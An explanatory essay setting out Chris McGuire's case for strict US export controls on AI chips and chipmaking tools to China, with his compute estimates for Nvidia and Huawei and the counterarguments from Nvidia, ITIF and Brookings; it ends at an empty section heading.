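# Chris McGuire's case for strict AI chip export controls on China

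## Who Chris McGuire is and how the chip controls work

Chris McGuire is an American policy analyst and former official who argues that the United States should refuse to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. He believes computing power is the United States' one large advantage over China in artificial intelligence, and that chip sales give it away. He helped write the Biden administration's export controls on both the chips and the machines, and since 2025 he has defended them publicly as a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank.

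### From arms control to chips

McGuire worked on nuclear weapons policy before he worked on chips. After two years at the consulting firm McKinsey, he joined the State Department and took on its US-Russia nuclear portfolio. The portfolio covered New START, which capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and the INF Treaty, which banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, published in autumn 2025, he said that he oversaw the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2018 and 2019, and that he came to see the work as "last century's strategic competition." He changed fields because he expected the next arms races to be in AI and other new technologies.

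Drawing on his earlier field, McGuire describes chip controls as a continuation of the Cold War policy under which the United States kept supercomputers away from the Soviet Union. The difference, he says, is that a supercomputer used to require a national laboratory and can now come in a box from Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips.

McGuire's first job in the new field was as director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the subject. The commission's final report came out in March 2021. According to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the report urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China licenses for advanced chipmaking tools by default. It also recommended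 making it formal policy to keep China's chip industry two generations behind, which regulators had long tried to do in practice. McGuire would soon work for people who considered that goal far too modest. It is hard to say how much of the 2021 advice was his, since the commission's *Staff List* places him among nearly thirty research staff.

From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in its profile *Chris McGuire*, says he "crafted and implemented" the administration's technology protection strategy, including all of its semiconductor export controls. He returned to the State Department for the first months of Donald Trump's second term, where he continued to estimate how much computing power China could muster,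 and then left government for CFR.

McGuire is therefore defending rules he helped write, as he says at the start of his testimony to a House subcommittee on November 20, 2025 (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). When he reports that the controls are working, he is judging his own work, which is a reason to treat his verdict with caution. He did not argue in public while he was an official, so his public record begins in 2025, and what he thought at the time of each decision comes mostly from his own later account. That account is not especially flattering to the administration he served, though. He told ChinaTalk that the first rules contained "big fundamental errors" and that the government took too long to correct them. By November 2026, when smuggled Nvidia chips were in the news, the Council on Foreign Relations was listing appearances by him on CNBC, CNN and National Public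 Radio within days of each other.

### What the rules measure

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centers. Engineers train a model by feeding it an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, because they have to compute with the weights again for each word, or piece of a word, that the model produces.

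McGuire's argument leans on a regularity that holds at both stages. More computing power in training tends to give a more capable model, and more of it at the time of use lets the model work longer on a question, which tends to improve the answer. The total, usually shortened to "compute," is a simple product, as he explained on a CFR podcast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*: the number of chips multiplied by how good each one is. Ten chips of a given speed and fifty chips of a fifth of that speed come to the same amount. (He grants that other things matter too, memory among them.)

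To regulate chips, the government needs a way to measure their performance. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so without multiplying by length, the same chip would score differently depending on the number format used.

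TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but not its memory bandwidth, which is how much data it can move to and from memory each second. A chip running a model has to fetch the model's weights from memory and can spend much of its time waiting for them. Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip made for China, calculates slowly enough to have passed under the TPP limit, but its fast memory makes it good for running models. McGuire and others who wanted the H20 controlled made this point, and bandwidth became a second limit when Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. The H20's memory speed comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. The United States also restricts HBM as a separate product.

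Both limits apply to individual chips, and neither caps how many a buyer may have, so before April 2025 a Chinese company could order as many H20s as Nvidia would supply. That is a strange gap for anyone who, like McGuire, counts total compute.

### Countries, companies and machines

A control also has to specify which buyers it covers. Country-wide controls restrict sales of a type of product to every buyer in China. Other controls apply only to buyers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods. A license requirement can amount to a ban or have little effect, depending on how often the department grants licenses. According to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the United States already required licenses before 2022 to export specific chip technologies to any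 Chinese buyer, and it approved most of them.

McGuire much prefers country-wide controls because lists of companies leave gaps. For years, a subsidiary of a listed company could keep buying unless the Commerce Department had listed it too. In his testimony, McGuire describes unlisted factories linked to Huawei, the Chinese technology company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, that are often across the street from listed ones. In September 2025, the department extended the restrictions to any company majority-owned by a listed one. McGuire welcomed the change but predicted that Chinese firms would respond by using shell companies to hold 51 percent stakes. The department suspended the rule for a year that November, during a trade truce with Beijing.

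*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, partly supports him. It found that listing a company reduces what that company can get when officials apply the restriction strictly, but that Chinese firms disguise their identities. Its finding on country-wide controls was less favorable to the Biden team, because for chipmaking tools these controls had kept only the most advanced machines out of China.

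Either kind of control can reach beyond American exports through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods that foreigners make with US technology. Since nobody can make an advanced chip without American equipment, the rule can cover all advanced chips. The first Trump administration used it to cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The Biden administration extended it from that one company, Huawei, to whole classes of chips and to China as a whole.

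Chipmaking tools fall under separate controls, which McGuire regards as the foundation of the rest, because a ban on selling chips means little if the buyer can make them. The most demanding tools are lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with ultraviolet light. The best of them use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and it has never sold one to China, because the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to forbid it. China has bought large numbers of the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and Chinese factories have used them to reach the 7-nanometer node. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.

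In his testimony McGuire sets out the American tool controls in four layers:

- a country-wide ban on the tools that advanced production requires, and on components specially designed for them;
- a ban on shipping any American tool at all, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips;
- a ban on Americans servicing equipment in such factories;
- Entity List restrictions on most of the Chinese companies that are trying to build tools of their own.

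Japan and the Netherlands also agreed to controls, but theirs are narrower. They still allow some DUV machines needed for advanced production to go to China, and allied technicians still service equipment in the most advanced Chinese factories. McGuire calls the American approach "relatively targeted" because the administration could have barred every tool containing any US technology, which would have stopped practically all sales of chipmaking equipment to China from any country.

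### From Sullivan's speech to the H200

The policy McGuire defends dates fairly precisely to September 16, 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security advisor, gave a speech on technology in Washington. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had long worked on a "sliding scale," content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

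The two aims produce different rules. If the goal is a gap of two generations, the limit on exports should rise whenever American chips improve, so China may buy better chips each year. If the goal is the largest possible lead, the limit stays fixed while American chips improve, and the gap widens every year. McGuire describes the Biden policy in the second way, as a line that the government holds while the gains compound. He also stretches the policy a little. Sullivan was speaking of certain key technologies, with chips as his example, whereas McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the goal should be the largest possible lead in AI itself. This bigger claim assumes that a lead in chips turns into a lead in AI.

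Three weeks after the speech, on October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept selling. A new rule in October 2023 dropped the data exchange condition. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limit. McGuire says that he and many colleagues wanted to control that chip as well, and that it "didn't happen."

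The last large Biden package on chipmaking tools and memory came on December 2, 2024. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, report that it added 140 companies to the Entity List, placed new restrictions on HBM, and widened the foreign direct product rule. McGuire says the wider rule was meant to close a gap that had let toolmakers supply restricted Chinese factories through overseas subsidiaries. It covered foreign tools that contained any US content, or even a single chip made with US equipment, but exempted thirty-three allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

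Trump at first went further than Biden, blocking the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on stock it could no longer sell. By July the government was promising licenses again, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. In the Fortune article *U.S.-China chip war*, Gordon (2025) connects the reversal to trade talks in which China was holding back rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Rush Doshi, a colleague of McGuire's at CFR, disputes that there was any bargain and says Beijing never asked for the chip.

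On December 8, 2025, Trump approved sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. Blackwell, the generation after it, stayed off limits. At a Council on Foreign Relations press briefing the next day, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, McGuire called the decision a "sea change." By his figures, the H200 was six times better than the best chip China could then get and nine times over the export limit. A formal rule with conditions followed in January 2026. Allowing the previous generation's best chip but not Blackwell is more or less the sliding scale that Sullivan had tried to retire, with a narrower gap than the 2021 commission had asked for.

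## McGuire's case for denying China chips and chipmaking tools

McGuire's objection to selling China the H200 starts from his view that AI may decide which country has the stronger economy and military in the coming decades. For that reason, he wants the largest possible lead over China instead of a fixed gap.

### Why the largest possible lead

The claim that AI will matter this much is a forecast, and McGuire was not certain of it when he helped write the controls. In an April 2026 podcast episode, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he recalled that some officials in 2021 and 2022 were completely convinced that models would keep improving as computing power grew. He put himself among those who considered it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee." They backed the controls anyway because they expected the policy to be worthwhile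 either way. He also says their thinking never depended on an "intelligence explosion," in which the first country with self-improving AI wins for good. That makes his argument stronger than the version Mallaby had heard in Silicon Valley, but also vaguer, because without a point at which one country wins for good, it is hard to say how much an extra month of lead matters.

McGuire is most specific about military uses of AI, and he gave ChinaTalk three examples. The first is logistics and decision-making. American forces can hit a target anywhere in the world within 24 hours partly because they have practiced moving tankers and supplies for decades, and AI that planned these movements well would let China skip much of that practice. The second is cyber operations, where a better model could find weaknesses and slip malware past defenses. The third is autonomous weapons. Thousands of drones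 working together without pilots would constantly query AI models, so an army would need a lot of computing power to run the models as well as to train them.

McGuire doesn't think limiting chip sales to civilian use helps much. He argues that China's chips are a single pool, so an American chip in a commercial data center frees a Chinese one for the army.

On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast on the chip war, James Lindsay asked McGuire whether China needs the best AI at all, since a Chinese system could be worse than American ones and still be good enough to locate American submarines or break into American networks. McGuire replied that when one AI system fights another, "there is a real chance that the better system will just win." This is a fair answer for cyber operations and drones, but a weaker one for submarines, because a system that can find them is useful even if the Americans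 have a better one.

He also conceded that a lead in AI only counts once a military is using the technology. If the United States is a year ahead but takes a year to field its systems, while China fields its own immediately, "then it's a tie." He called slow Pentagon procurement a possible Achilles heel.

Sebastian Mallaby, the CFR colleague who hosted the April 2026 episode, pressed McGuire on the same point. Mallaby had supported the controls in 2022 but had begun to doubt them, because Chinese labs were by then only three to six months behind, and differences in how quickly each country put AI to use could easily be larger than that. McGuire answered that no advantage in adoption could offset a lead of 18 to 24 months, and that the controls would have more effect as models needed more chips. He was defending the policy partly by the lead he expected it to produce later. But he also argued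 that even a lead of a few months is worth having now, because if China really is faster at adoption, equal technology would leave the United States behind.

### Safety agreements with China

Mallaby also worried that the controls harmed diplomacy with China. In his view, the United States had to choose in 2022 between keeping powerful AI from China and keeping it from terrorists or rogue states. By treating China as the enemy, it lost the partner it needed for the second goal. He was especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download, strip of their safeguards and run outside the developer's control. Many of the best come from China, so an American ban would achieve little alone.

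McGuire said that the Biden team had considered this path and rejected it. He thinks a world in which the two countries manage AI jointly is "profoundly more risky" than one in which the United States is well ahead. He also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, because Chinese officials see arms control as a trick the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Mallaby had just come back from China with a different impression. He had met academics and company heads who were thinking about how to keep AI in line with human intentions.

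McGuire and Mallaby disagree mainly about what talks with China require. McGuire favors talks, and he pointed out that Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on locks to prevent the use of stolen nuclear weapons while they were rivals in nearly everything else. He thinks China has its own reasons to sign an agreement on freely available models that help people make biological weapons, since no government wants them, so the United States need not offer chips in return. Mallaby thinks denying China chips makes Beijing unwilling to agree. Neither could point to a real negotiation that would settle the question.

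### Why chips

McGuire compares the United States and China on each input to AI and finds a large American lead only in hardware. He told Lindsay that China has about four times as many people to draw on and that its engineers are good enough for American labs to hire. China also has at least as much data, and its companies are quicker to build applications. It can add electricity without the permitting fights that hold up American data centers. He sees no big advantage for either side in algorithms. In print he says that China "matches or surpasses" the United States in everything but hardware. He was a bit more cautious with Lindsay, saying that American universities still attract the very best people and that the United States still leads in high-quality research.

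Hardware matters more because the need for it keeps growing. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article, McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. A country whose chip supply grows more slowly than that falls further behind every year, even if its factories are expanding. By April 2026 he was saying it was "not impossible" that China would be unable to train a frontier model in a reasonable time by 2027 or 2028 unless the United States supplied the chips.

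McGuire's best evidence comes from Chinese leaders in government and industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he notes that China's premier, Li Qiang, and Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, have both named American chip controls as the country's biggest constraint in AI. Both would like the controls lifted, but it would be odd for them to say this if Huawei could fill the gap.

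McGuire admits that distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, weakens this step of his argument. He told Mallaby that it lets Chinese labs follow American progress with less computing power, and that it helps them more as American models get better. A lead in chips therefore doesn't produce an equal lead in AI. McGuire treats this as a reason to tighten the rest of the controls.

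### Counting Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

The Trump administration approved the H200 partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. McGuire's December 2025 article responds to that concern mainly by comparing the total computing power of the chips each company makes. He calculates each total by multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would make four to five million chips in 2025. Huawei's output is much less certain. The Commerce Department put China's 2025 output at 200,000 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. McGuire uses the highest public estimate for his median case and doubles it for his high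 case.

| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% |

A simplified version of the 2025 calculation, using only numbers from the article, gives a result close to McGuire's. The unit is one Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time.

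- Blackwells made up 80 percent of Nvidia's 4.5 million chips. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as a 910C, so 3.6 million × 5 = 18 million units.
- The other 20 percent were Hoppers, the H200's generation. A 910C has 80 percent of an H200's TPP, which makes a Hopper worth 1.25 units, and 0.9 million × 1.25 = 1.1 million.
- Nvidia's total is then about 19.1 million units. Huawei's 400,000 chips equal 2.1 percent of that, and 800,000 equal 4.2 percent.

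McGuire puts the shares at under 3 percent and about 5 percent. The simplified calculation is probably lower because it counts every Blackwell as equal to the best one. If the average Blackwell counted as four units, the shares would be 2.6 and 5.2 percent.

The 2025 figure is solid enough, at least if Huawei's output was anywhere near the public estimates. The 2027 figure depends more on how much each company's chips improve. In the high case, Huawei's chip count grows fivefold in two years while Nvidia's grows 2.25-fold. If the quality gap stayed the same, Huawei's share would rise to about 11 percent. It falls to 2 percent only because McGuire expects Nvidia's chips to improve enormously and Huawei's hardly at all. He bases this mainly on the two companies' published plans.

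Under those plans, Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in the second half of 2027. Huawei's chips for 2026, the Ascend 950 line, would have a lower TPP than the 910C it was already selling. McGuire suspects that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is struggling to make good AI chips in volume. He adds that many or even all of the earlier Ascends may have contained dies from TSMC, which illicitly made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. In the ChinaTalk interview he also mentioned a more mundane explanation, that the 910C has two dies and the new chip may have only one.

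McGuire's 17-fold estimate, from December, is lower than his earlier ones. He told ChinaTalk in autumn 2025 that the gap in 2027 would be 26-fold, and he testified in November that Huawei's best chip would be 4 percent as powerful as Nvidia's, a 25-fold gap. He doesn't explain the change. All three comparisons use the same Huawei plan, but in December he also drew on SemiAnalysis's reporting about Nvidia's future chips, so the most likely cause is a more modest estimate for Nvidia. (The "4 percent" he quoted to Mallaby in April 2026 is a separate figure, for Huawei's total output that year.) Huawei would still be far behind, but a forecast that fell by a third in a few weeks should probably have a wider margin of error than he gives it.

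To show that the H200 is far better for training than anything China has, McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200. But according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, the test concerned inference, which means running a finished model, so it doesn't directly support his claim about training. The number reached the English-language press through a Chinese outlet, AGI Hunt, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference*.

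The mistake may not help his case, because Chinese firms have had the most trouble moving training off Nvidia hardware, and a true training figure could well be lower than 60 percent. However, by 2026 a Huawei-led team had used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek models with 1.6 trillion weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Post-training refines a model after its main training run. None of this affects the totals in the table, because McGuire calculated them from advertised TPP.

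Several of his simplifications favor Huawei. He assumes that Chinese engineers can link any number of weaker chips without losing performance. Even then, Huawei's big multi-rack systems don't make up for its weaker chips, because its computing power depends on how many of those systems it can fill. He also leaves out other American and Chinese chipmakers. He estimates that Google's AI chips alone had about 34 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, while the Chinese firm Cambricon would add only about 12 percent to Huawei's total.

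Huawei's 5 percent measures how well China could replace American chips, which is what the H200 debate was about. The comparison doesn't show how much computing power each country has, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use chips they bought earlier, smuggle in or rent abroad. However, McGuire says that well over half of global compute is in the United States.

### What three million H200s would add

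If Huawei makes so little, even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot for China. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, about 9 percent of Nvidia's output of computing power that year. He calculated that China would then acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. In his contribution to the CFR brief on the H200, he said the sales would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026.

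His own inputs support this. Each H200 counts as 1.25 910Cs, so three million H200s equal 3.75 million 910Cs. In the high case for 2026, Huawei's two million chips equal somewhat less than two million 910Cs, because half of them are the weaker 950s. The total is well over five million 910Cs, while the four million 950s of 2027 would still equal less than four million.

McGuire expected the chips to end up in a few very large data centers. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips and another 4.5 million in 2027, and each company put its share in one place, each site would be larger than any data center running in December 2025. He also feared that China would have enough chips to build data centers abroad and compete with American cloud companies in developing countries, which it had not been doing.

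The three million figure is the shaky part of McGuire's argument. He defended it by noting that Nvidia used to get 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China, so 9 percent of its computing power was plausible. But the rule that followed in January 2026 capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, put the resulting limit at about 890,000 chips in its brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. That is equivalent to 1.1 million 910Cs, which is still more than Huawei's whole 2026 output in the median case, but only a little over half of it in the high case. Sales at that limit would give China a big boost, but not the two- or three-year jump that McGuire described.

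### The machines behind the chips

McGuire's case depends on China being unable to make good chips in quantity, so in his November 2025 testimony he calls controls on chipmaking tools "the single most decisive leverage point" that the United States has.

McGuire thinks China can be held back in chipmaking, even though it has caught up in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, because chipmaking machines are so hard to build. An EUV lithography machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, each a quarter as wide as a human hair. The droplets turn to plasma and give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors carry the light to the silicon, and they must be so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its highest bump would be under two centimeters. The machine has more than 100,000 parts. DUV machines are nearly as hard to build, and a factory also needs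 tools that etch, deposit, clean and inspect layers a few atoms thick.

Five companies (three American, one Dutch and one Japanese) hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent in 2023, and only 14 percent of the market at home, though their share had more than doubled since 2020. McGuire says a factory using only Chinese tools could probably reach only the 90-nanometer node, which the industry first sold in 2004.

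But Chinese factories can also use foreign tools, and McGuire's testimony criticizes US allies for supplying them. In 2024 China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those purchases made up 70 percent of the company's worldwide total, and Dutch rules still allowed them. McGuire believes that these machines will form the core of China's AI chip production. Japanese companies and others also sell parts to Chinese toolmakers that American firms may not supply. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron, the big Japanese toolmaker, more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that were off limits to American companies.

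McGuire's main remedies go well beyond closing those gaps. He would ban selling anyone in China a tool that can handle 300-millimeter wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print all advanced chips. The rule would be easy to apply because inspectors would not have to work out which factory a machine was really for. It would also affect many ordinary chips, because most factories at the 90-nanometer node and below use the same wafers. McGuire counts this as a benefit. China made 34 percent of the world's older types of chips in 2023, and he cites a projection that its share will reach 47 percent in 2027.

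McGuire would use the same method with allies that Washington used for its 2022 controls on Russia. The United States would suspend allies' exemptions from the foreign direct product rule and restore each country's exemption once its rules matched US rules. He would also stop foreign technicians from servicing controlled equipment in China. This may be the most powerful of the three measures, because it would affect machines China already owns. He says China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's technicians.

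He says much less about what the controls would cost toolmakers and allies. In 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold China over $20 billion of equipment, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion, and every major toolmaker got about 40 percent of its revenue there. McGuire uses these sums to show the size of the loophole, but they also roughly measure the business that the companies and two close allies could lose. When Lindsay raised the allies' position, McGuire acknowledged that the controls were very hard for them, but said the toolmakers had plenty of other customers because countries everywhere were building advanced factories.

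A year later, Congress was considering part of McGuire's program in the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all ASML's immersion DUV machines to China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) wrote on December 5 that he expected lawmakers to pass the act by the end of the year.

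## The case for selling chips, and McGuire's replies

Most people who want to sell AI chips to China share McGuire's aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI, but they disagree with him about how the sales would affect that lead. The dispute doesn't follow party lines. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that January that the H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization. The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales in separate testimony.

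### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Jensen Huang and officials in the Trump administration argue that if American companies don't supply China, Huawei will. Developers write AI software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another kind takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers write for Nvidia's chips, Huawei earns less and has fewer users, and Nvidia benefits from the software they build and share. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, warned a House subcommittee in November 2025 that chip controls could deprive Nvidia and AMD of the worldwide base of developers their lead depends on (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*).

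The argument is more urgent if China has nearly caught up, and in autumn 2025 Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire agreed with the host of ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider, that this was "patently false." He thought US policy was partly to blame for such claims, because if the government only allows chips slightly better than the best Chinese one, a company that wants to sell more has a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are. That motive is plausible, but the comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's output is better evidence against Huang's claim.

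McGuire's main reply is that Chinese companies want far more AI chips than Chinese factories can make, so Beijing can guarantee a buyer for every domestic chip and still let Nvidia's chips in. Huawei would lose no sales, and China would end up with more compute. Beijing was already reserving part of the market for domestic chips in November 2025, when it ordered state-funded data centers to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025).

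This answers the point about Huawei's revenue, at least while the shortage lasts, but it doesn't really answer the one about software. If Nvidia had sold China the three million H200s that McGuire feared, and Huawei had supplied one or two million chips, most Chinese developers would probably have been working on Nvidia's chips, which is what Huang wants. Without American chips, more of them have to learn to use Huawei's.

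McGuire's second reply is that Huang and the administration want China to depend on the wrong thing. At the Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the H200, the moderator asked about the view of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the United States should "flood the zone" with its technology. McGuire said this was completely the right approach, but that American technology meant American chips in American clouds running American models. The Chinese equivalent would be Huawei chips in Alibaba's cloud running DeepSeek's models. Selling Nvidia chips to Alibaba replaces the Chinese chips but strengthens the Chinese cloud and models.

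McGuire seems to have the stronger argument. Software habits tie developers to a supplier slowly, whereas chips add to China's compute as soon as they are installed. Buyers also keep the chips if relations worsen. But his objection depends on China's chip shortage. He told ChinaTalk that it "would be a different conversation" if China could meet its own demand with domestic chips, so his argument weakens as Huawei makes more of them.

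### Whether the controls helped Huawei

The most common objection to the controls is that they backfire. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that a shortage of American chips gives China more reason to invest in its own and gives Huawei a bigger market to sell to. It adds that AI will increasingly run partly in data centers and partly on devices such as phones, laptops, cars and factory equipment, and that Huawei's devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If Huawei's AI chips were about as good as Nvidia's, customers there might find it easiest to buy everything from Huawei. The commentary therefore recommends letting American companies sell China highly capable chips, though not their best.

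The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, uses Huawei's history to support the backfire argument. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from spring 2025, recounts that TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019. After the United States cut off that supply, Huawei moved production to mainland China and had a slightly better version by 2022. Analysts expected the next version, the 910C, to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

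McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He says that by 2019 Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, but then made no AI chips until 2024 because it had lost access to TSMC. He and ITIF disagree about the dates. However, TSMC illicitly made dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of what looked like Chinese manufacturing progress was Taiwanese, which counts against ITIF's version.

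McGuire also says that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before the controls. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast with James Lindsay, he pointed to the government's five-year plans and its Made in China 2025 program. ITIF's own figures support this. China set up national chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first fund came eight years before the October 2022 rule. The largest increase came after the rule, though, so the controls may still have sped up the effort.

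An old government policy doesn't show that the controls had no effect on private companies. A firm like Alibaba had little reason to use an inferior chip while it could buy Nvidia's. In *Could the Nvidia Scandal Change America's China Strategy?* (Sacks and Vinjamuri, 2026), Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, argues that the controls led Chinese companies to innovate and link up their domestic supply chains. Michael Horowitz, a CFR colleague of McGuire's who called the H200 decision an own goal, largely concedes the point. He said at the briefing that export controls cause innovation and substitution, and that they "generally buy you time."

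McGuire's best answer is that extra demand can't produce chips without the machines to make them. China has all the money and energy it needs, he told Lindsay, but not the tools. This is convincing as long as the tools are unavailable, but McGuire testified that China was buying large numbers of DUV machines. If those purchases continue, the demand that chip controls create will help pay for more Chinese factories. The chip controls therefore depend on the tool controls.

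ITIF would keep the strictest tool controls and drop most of the chip controls, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." McGuire's experience negotiating with allies suggests a problem. He said at the briefing that, until the United States restricted chips, allied governments asked why they should withhold chipmaking machines when China could simply buy the chips. Selling the H200 gives them reason to ask again. Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia* discusses the same "strategic contradiction," in which Washington exports 5-nanometer AI chips while trying to stop China from making chips at 14 or 16 nanometers.

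The Brookings point about Huawei's devices matters less for now. Brookings says the danger arises only if the best American chips are barely better than Huawei's, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans suggest the gap will widen. McGuire adds that Huawei would have to meet Chinese demand before it could export much. He also worries that if the US sold China good chips but not the best, the limit on what could be sold would keep rising. In December 2025, the administration was reportedly considering a policy that might allow sales of each top chip after eighteen months. McGuire said that under that policy, Washington would be discussing Blackwell sales within a few months.

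### Lost sales and research

ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support a leading chip company. Each generation of chips costs more to develop than the last, and firms use worldwide sales to pay for the next. On this view, keeping Nvidia out of China would eventually slow its work on new chips.

McGuire replies that Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill. Chips for China and chips for America compete for the same TSMC production time and high-bandwidth memory, so a sale to a Chinese company may make an American one wait. For this reason, some members of Congress backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, which would have given American buyers first refusal on controlled chips. At the briefing, Rush Doshi argued that Nvidia could earn the same money from American customers, and that sales to China would create few manufacturing jobs in the United States because TSMC makes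 the chips in Taiwan.

That is a good answer for 2025, but it is weaker in the long run because it depends on a shortage, and a company planning years ahead has to consider what happens when supply catches up. It also doesn't address the $5.5 billion charge Nvidia took on the H20. ITIF complains that the government penalized Nvidia for following the rules, since Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with them before the limit was changed. A stricter limit in 2023, which McGuire had favored, would have avoided that loss.

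The toolmakers have a stronger complaint than Nvidia does, because they still depend on China for much of their revenue.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that restricting commercial products has downsides, but that keeping the American lead in compute outweighs them. How persuasive that is depends on how much one expects from AI. He said at the briefing that selling the H200 would be logical if AI turned out to be overvalued, but that it made no sense for an administration that treated AI as vital in its other policies. Horowitz offered a more sympathetic defense of the sales, arguing that if the competition lasts a generation, no single chip may matter very much, so American companies might as well export.

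### What Ball and McGuire told Congress about tools

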